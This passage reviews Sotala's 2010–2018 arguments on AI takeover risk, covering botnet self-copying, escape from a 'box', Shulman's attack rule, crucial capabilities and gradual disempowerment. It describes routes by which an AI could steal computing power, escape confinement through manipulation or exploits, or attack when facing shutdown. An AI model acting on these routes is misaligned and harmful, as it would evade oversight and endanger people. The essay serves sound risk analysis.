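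Alternatively, an AI might steal computing power through a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over. In 2012 Sotala estimated that one mind could make 12,000 copies of itself this way, a figure that can be reconstructed from his inputs. Folding@home, a project that ran scientific calculations on volunteers' computers, reached 10^15 FLOPS with 290,000 active clients, or about 3.4 × 10^9 FLOPS per client. Sotala assumed computers a hundred times as powerful and a botnet of 350,000 computers, the largest estimate available. Such a botnet would supply 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPS, enough to run 12,000 minds at 10^13 FLOPS each.

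Sotala called this relatively conservative, but other researchers thought botnets rarely had more than a few thousand working machines. The table shows how much the answer depends on the number of working machines and the computing power a mind needs, again ignoring the difference between OPS and FLOPS.

| Needed for one mind | Copies on 3,000 machines | Copies on 350,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
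| 10^13 (Sotala) | 100 | 12,000 |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 10 | 1,200 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom) | None | 1 |

By Sotala's estimate, each copy would need about thirty home computers to run. Spreading its thinking across that many connected machines could make it very slow. Data centres would be much better for running copies, but their owners would also be more likely to notice.

The claim that copies of an AI would coordinate perfectly is stronger than the claim that an AI could copy itself. People in large groups often leave the work to others, because each person's contribution makes little difference and everybody shares the benefit. Sotala argued that identical minds with no self-interest would not have this problem. But copies with the same goal can still misunderstand each other, duplicate work or wait for information. They are also likely to share blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake.

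In a small test, Jaffe and Sherburn had one instance of Opus 4.8 plan experiments for another to carry out, and compared the pair with a single instance doing everything. The pair's efficiency was 0.84 times the human experts' and the single agent's was 0.80, a difference well within the margin of error. The pair cost nearly twice as much, partly because the set-up included other agents to monitor their messages and answer questions. Being the same model gave the pair no obvious advantage, though Jaffe and Sherburn tested only a pair, not a society of agents, and deliberately withheld some information from the planner.

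Bach, another contributor to the Munich conference, objected that companies, governments and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. In Bach's view, AGI would make such organisations stronger without changing anything fundamental. Sotala answered that an organisation can add people but cannot make them think faster or redesign their minds. Organisations also become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups inside them can divert them from their goals.

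The reply is convincing if AI copies really do cooperate better than employees. Bach's comparison also leaves out that organisations are controllable partly because their staff can refuse an order, resign or go to the police. A company of AI copies with a shared goal might have no members willing to do any of these things.

### Understanding other minds

The last item on the list is a human weakness: people tend to picture other minds as human, even when told not to. Sotala's evidence is a 1996 study by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil of how people think of God, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. Sotala adds that the brain systems people use to understand others overlap with those they use to think about themselves. An AI built differently might therefore be very hard to understand intuitively.

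Sotala expected an AI to have difficulty understanding people too, until it developed special mental machinery for modelling them. A language model, however, is trained on an enormous record of how people argue, worry and persuade before anyone uses it. Its fluent, human-sounding answers may also make people's intuitions about it more accurate in everyday use but more misleading where it differs from humans.

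It is less clear how well such a model can predict people. TASTE partly tests this by having a model anticipate experts' preferences, and the best model did worse than other experts. But that is a narrow professional judgement, so the result is weak evidence about flattery or fraud. The 2017 paper gives another reason for caution, because its list of professions that gain little from experience includes clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and parole officers, whose work is largely predicting people. An AI could collect far more feedback than a parole officer, but some human behaviour may be hard to predict regardless. Manipulation requires less accuracy, because a manipulator who can approach a million people needs only a few of them to respond.

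Sotala does not mention that people can also copy an AI, put it in the same situation a thousand times with small changes, and see what it does. This gives people an advantage because the AI can't do the same to them, but it helps only if the AI behaves in tests as it would elsewhere.

### From advantages to loss of control

Sotala concludes from all this that an AI "can become close to impossible for humanity to effectively control". This is a reasonable claim about what is possible, since the advantages are compatible and an AI with all of them to a high degree would be a formidable opponent. But the paper gives no probabilities, so there is little support for treating the claim as a forecast.

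It also matters how many advantages an AI would need. If each of the four kinds had a 50% chance of appearing, independently of the others, the chance of getting all four would be about 6% and the chance of getting at least one about 94%. But they are not independent, since better hardware makes copying easier and allows more careful reasoning. This raises the chance of getting all four above 6% and lowers the chance of getting at least one below 94%. Sotala doesn't say whether one large advantage would be enough.

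The paper also compares an AI with people who have no AI of their own. Developers could use other models to monitor a powerful one, if they could trust those models. They could also withhold much of what an AI's advantages depend on, such as spare hardware, access to the training process and permission to run copies. But they have a strong reason to provide these things, because a model meant to speed up AI research needs chips for experiments and a role in designing its successor.

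## From a list of advantages to disjunctive scenarios, 2012 to 2018

In 2010 Sotala mentioned the people who build and run an AI only to note their biases. Over the next eight years he added them to his argument in a journal paper, a survey, some blog posts and a book chapter. By 2018 the original list of advantages was one part of a larger scheme.

### The list in 2012

In 2012, Sotala widened the list to cover any mind that runs on a computer, including brain emulations. He also adopted a broader measure than intelligence, which Yudkowsky had called "optimization power". It means an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on its allies and resources as well as its intelligence. An advantage is anything that could help digital minds gain more of this power than people have.

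"Other advantages from software" became co-operative advantages. Besides copying, these now included clearer communication and shared skills, so that once one mind had mastered a skill, the rest could install it. Sotala moved human biases from the self-improvement category to the human handicaps, and added a bias with a social origin: people may have evolved to hold beliefs that win them allies, whether or not the beliefs are true.

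Self-improvement now included editing one's own motives and designing new mental modules, such as a sense for computer code that works like vision does for objects. A copy saved while fresh could replace an emulated worker who grew tired. But editing motives is risky because a mind might make itself believe it had reached its goals and then not want to undo the change.

Sotala noticed that these advantages depend on one another. Nearly all of those unrelated to hardware require minds that are easy to understand and modify, so if minds turn out to be hard to modify, many of the advantages weaken together.

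The paper ends by warning that hard takeoff may have received too much attention. Sotala thought it prudent to plan for one, since it leaves people the least time to react. But he argued that debates over its plausibility distract from the possible danger of digital minds that develop over years or decades. Such minds might stay weak for a long time until a breakthrough made them powerful, or hold each other in check until something upset the balance.

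### Two lines of argument

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the slow case equal weight in their survey, which came out as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2015. In one of their arguments, firms replace workers with machines when the machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate. Narrow AI needs a major redesign for each new task, so the remaining work increasingly demands flexibility, which raises the reward for building an AGI. As people come to rely on AGIs, they hand over more decisions, and the AGIs become harder to replace "even if they no longer remained subservient".

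The other line of argument is that the number or intelligence of AGIs could jump suddenly through a hardware overhang, a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion.

An advantage of the automation argument is that it doesn't depend on any breakthrough after AGI itself. Its early steps are also familiar. In 2000, the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. The later steps are less secure. People depend completely on electricity grids without having lost control to them, so dependence alone doesn't lead to loss of control. The machines must also make decisions, and their aims must differ from those of the people they serve.

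### Answering the critics in 2016

Some critics objected that an AI catastrophe would require a long chain of events. They argued that an AI would have to escape, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do so before anybody noticed, and that if any step failed there would be no catastrophe. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of posts from 2016, Sotala replied that the scenarios are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several pathways could be sufficient, so blocking one leaves the others open.

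The opening post applies this to power, using the three sudden routes from the survey plus the gradual one. The next, Sotala (2016), applies it to autonomy. A common reassurance is that developers will keep a dangerous AI in a "box", cut off from the world. Sotala gives three ways for that to fail:

- The AI escapes, by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness.
- Somebody lets it out. A company may want an edge over its competitors, or a designer may think that confining a mind is wrong. The developers may believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is safe. A dying person, or the losing side in a war, might prefer a small chance of rescue to near-certain death.
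- The AI stays in the box but runs things anyway, because people stop checking its advice. Officials who follow a procedure to the letter avoid blame for mistakes, and following an AI's recommendations would protect them even better.

The commercial motive is the most convincing of these. Sotala's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Algorithmic trading continued afterwards, which suggests that firms will accept a large risk of malfunction if the profits are high enough.

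This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a secure box solves the problem, but it doesn't entirely remove the chain of conditions. An AI still needs both power and autonomy, and Sotala shows that it could gain each in several ways.

Two further posts considered how many AIs there would be. Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, thought that competition made a single project unlikely to keep a long lead. Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, discussed the writer Magnus Vinding's argument against the scenario of a lone AI outgrowing the world. Vinding argued that the important part of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that people achieve most of their goals with tools and knowledge supplied by others. A lone AI would therefore also do better to trade than to reinvent everything.

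Sotala turned this objection into another route, "collective takeoff", in which AIs trade mostly with each other because they communicate faster that way. He illustrated it with an example from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, in which an AI economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years. This is still fast growth, since the economy more than triples every year.

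### The 2018 chapter

Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) combined all this into one scheme with five parts: how large an advantage the AI gains, when it turns against people, where its capability comes from, how it becomes autonomous, and how many AIs there are. A Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, appeared in 2024.

Bostrom had defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Sotala thought this threshold was too high, because an AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world. So he introduced the major strategic advantage, a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning one that might cause ten million deaths or more. This is easier to get than a decisive advantage, and some defences might prevent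 world domination but not a major strategic advantage.

Lowering the bar raises a new question. An AI that can take over the world has little reason to strike before it is ready, but a weaker one might strike early. Sotala uses a simple rule from Shulman, in which P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success and U is how much it values each outcome. It attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

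Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one 0. If cooperating is worth 60, it attacks only when it rates its chances above 60%. If it learns that its developers mean to shut it down, cooperating may be worth only 5, and a 6% chance of success is enough. An AI that valued the people now alive would put a lower value on any victory that killed many of them. One that needed human-run power stations would also hesitate to wreck the economy. This calculation assumes a rational AI, and Sotala lists irrationality as a factor that can make an attack either more or less likely.

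Sotala's summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, combines the five parts into sample scenarios. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AIs that don't share human values and aren't yet very capable. Each AI suspects that some other prototype is stronger, so it has little to gain by waiting and, by Shulman's rule, attacks even when its odds are poor. People contain the attacks, but only after catastrophic damage.

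The scenario is coherent, but it requires a lot to be true at once. Several AIs must be capable enough to kill millions, and all of them must judge that their position will only get worse. People would also have to respond slowly, because the first failed attack would be a clear warning to shut down or restrict the rest.

"The gradual takeover" has no such warning. Companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to narrow AI systems. Upgrades make some of these systems generally intelligent, and eventually they make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but too much depends on the systems, which are profitable and do their jobs well. Sotala classes the advantage as major rather than decisive, presumably because the power is spread over many AIs. He leaves out the ending, in which the AIs stop serving people, though a sceptic would most want that step explained.

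The table shows where the four categories of 2010 ended up. The matches are approximate.

| In the 2010 paper | Nearest part of the 2018 scheme | What is new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Hardware overhang, speed explosion | The speed explosion, added in 2012 |
| Self-improvement and architecture | Intelligence explosion | Little |
| Other software advantages, mainly copying | Hardware overhang (many copies), collective takeoff | Trade among AIs with different goals |
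| Human handicaps | No heading of their own; closest are social manipulation and misplaced confidence in an AI's safety | The biases of the people in charge now matter |
| Nothing | Major strategic advantage | New in 2018, with the survey's figure of ten million deaths |
| Nothing | Threshold for turning against people | New in 2018 as a separate part |
| A passing mention of botnets and of modelling people | Crucial capabilities | New in 2018 |
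| Nothing | Voluntary release, or control from inside the box | Set out in the 2016 posts, from material in the survey |
| A remark that copyable workers could dominate the economy | Gradual shift of power | A full argument from the survey onwards |
| Nothing | One AI or several | Added in 2016 |

The 2010 paper lists sources of capability but contains no scenarios, and Sotala never calls its argument disjunctive. That idea came later, though it was easy to build on the list because each source could operate without the others.

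Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also listed the advantages of digital minds, dividing them into hardware, such as speed and storage, and software, such as easy copying, editing and shared memory. Much of this overlaps with Sotala's 2012 list. The survey was written before the book appeared, but the 2018 chapter matches its own three sudden routes to Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence: the overhang to collective superintelligence, the speed explosion to speed superintelligence, and the intelligence explosion to quality superintelligence.

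Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) instead classifies cases by whether an AI becomes dangerous before or after deployment and whether the cause is deliberate action, a mistake, the environment or the AI itself. It is more about how an AI becomes harmful, which Sotala mostly doesn't discuss, than about how it becomes powerful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says there is still a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become catastrophic. Sotala's scenarios, at a paragraph each, are too short to fill that gap.

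### Crucial capabilities

A crucial capability is a single ability that could make an AI dangerous without general superiority. Sotala names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How much ability an AI would need depends on the defences it faces. Sotala adds that mass killing doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. Because an AI would only have to lead in one dangerous ability, the concept also answers the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions and no machine will lead in all of them.

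On cyberwarfare, Sotala cites attacks that people had already carried out. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care. Another attack disconnected three substations in Ukraine and cut power to about half the homes in a region of 1.3 million people. An AI that was good at hacking and little else might do as much damage.

Neither attack came near ten million deaths, however, and Sotala acknowledged that no recorded cyberattack had yet killed anyone directly. Biological weapons come closer to that scale, since the Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. Sotala thinks the world escaped such disasters because of the values of the people in charge, not because mass killing is too difficult for human minds.

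That is a fair point about intelligence, but a weapons programme on the Soviet scale also needed factories and staff. An AI that knew how to make a virus would still need somebody to make it. Sotala partly answers this by arguing that one crucial capability can help with another, since an AI skilled at social manipulation could recruit people to do what it can't. The danger may therefore depend more often on a combination of abilities than on a single one.

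### Gradual loss of power

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, developed the slow route much further. They argued that people could lose influence without coordinated power-seeking by AIs, because machines would become more competitive at nearly everything society needs people for, including work, decisions, art and companionship. For example, governments have had to take some notice of their citizens because they needed their taxes and labour, and a government that drew its revenue from AI would need them less.

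A mostly favourable response, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, notes that gradual disempowerment is a lot like a slow takeoff and is gradual only compared with the standard story of a sudden coup. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* also focuses on how systems take power from their participants, because it holds that greedy individuals succeed only where the system makes that possible. Bales (2025) likewise develops a threat model in which no single actor dominates the world.

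People might still own the machines and live on the profits. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) accepts this possibility but doubts that it will happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own everything at the start. One way they could lose ownership appears in the 2018 chapter, where Sotala cites legal scholars who argue that someone in the United States could register a company, put an AI in charge and then withdraw, leaving a legal entity that no human controls.

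Ownership alone might shift slowly, though. Suppose such companies begin with 1% of all capital and grow by 20% a year, while human-owned capital grows by 15% because its owners spend some of the returns. The companies would need about 108 years to catch up, or about 37 if they grew by 30% a year. People could lose control much sooner if they kept their shares but let AI managers decide what to do with them. This is Sotala's case of the AI that stays in its box but still runs things.

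### Testing the disjunctive claim

Sotala is right that blocking one route is not enough in practice, but it is harder to say how much having multiple routes raises the total risk.

Suppose an AI could gain catastrophic power by four independent routes, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Suppose also that no route leads to harm unless the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, and that such a conflict is 20% likely. The overall chance of harm is then 0.2 × 34%, or about 7%.

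Sotala's chapter separates the claim that an AI could become capable of great harm from the claim that its values might lead it to do harm, and examines only capability. He takes the division partly from a model by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who drew AI catastrophe as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how a system can fail. At the top of their tree, catastrophe requires both a superintelligence with a decisive advantage and unsafe actions by it. Similarly, in the AI Impacts version of the standard argument, AIs become more capable than people, which lets them take control, and they have different goals from people. The fast and slow routes are variations within that argument, and all of them require the difference in goals.

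In the example, completely blocking one of the four routes would reduce the risk from 7% to about 5%, while halving the chance of conflicting goals would reduce it to about 3.5%. The routes may also depend on the same capability conditions, such as plentiful hardware or minds that are easy to modify. If all four always succeeded or failed together, the 34% would fall to 10%, before accounting for the AI's goals.

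Other considerations raise the figure again. Gradual disempowerment may not require AIs with hostile goals. If one of the four routes avoids the 20% condition and the other three don't, the total rises from 7% to about 15%, so an independent route strengthens the argument far more than another variation on the same scenario. Having more AIs also raises the total, to 30% for five AIs that each have a separate 7% chance of causing a catastrophe. That is probably too high, because developers who use similar methods will tend to produce AIs with similar goals, and because well-behaved AIs might help to stop the others. Sotala makes the second point, but adds that defenders have to stop every attack, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

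The scheme has four sources of capability, three ways to autonomy, two levels of advantage and either one AI or several, which makes 48 combinations even without the threshold for attack. Counting each combination as a separate route would be a mistake, because each requires several details to hold at once and many overlap.

The same dispute appears in later attempts to estimate the risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which disaster requires several conditions together, so disaster is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Its example of a conjunctive model is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith estimated the probabilities of six steps, from people building advanced AI agents by 2070 to a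 permanent catastrophe, with each step conditional on the ones before. He multiplied them and got about 5%, but later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that people had this backwards, and that survival needs several things to go right. In his view, researchers must solve the technical problem, the organisations that build AI must act well, and the wider world must allow them to. If there were four such requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met given that the others were, the chance of survival would be 41%.

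Logic doesn't settle which description is correct, because if a disaster needs several conditions, people can avoid it by preventing any one of them. But the choice of description can bias the estimate of risk. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, so someone who splits the path to disaster into ten likely steps will feel fairly safe, while someone who splits the path to survival that way will not. Carlsmith and Soares's underlying disagreement is about how things would go by default, and in particular how hard it is to give an AI goals that people can live with. Sotala leaves that question to others in his chapter.
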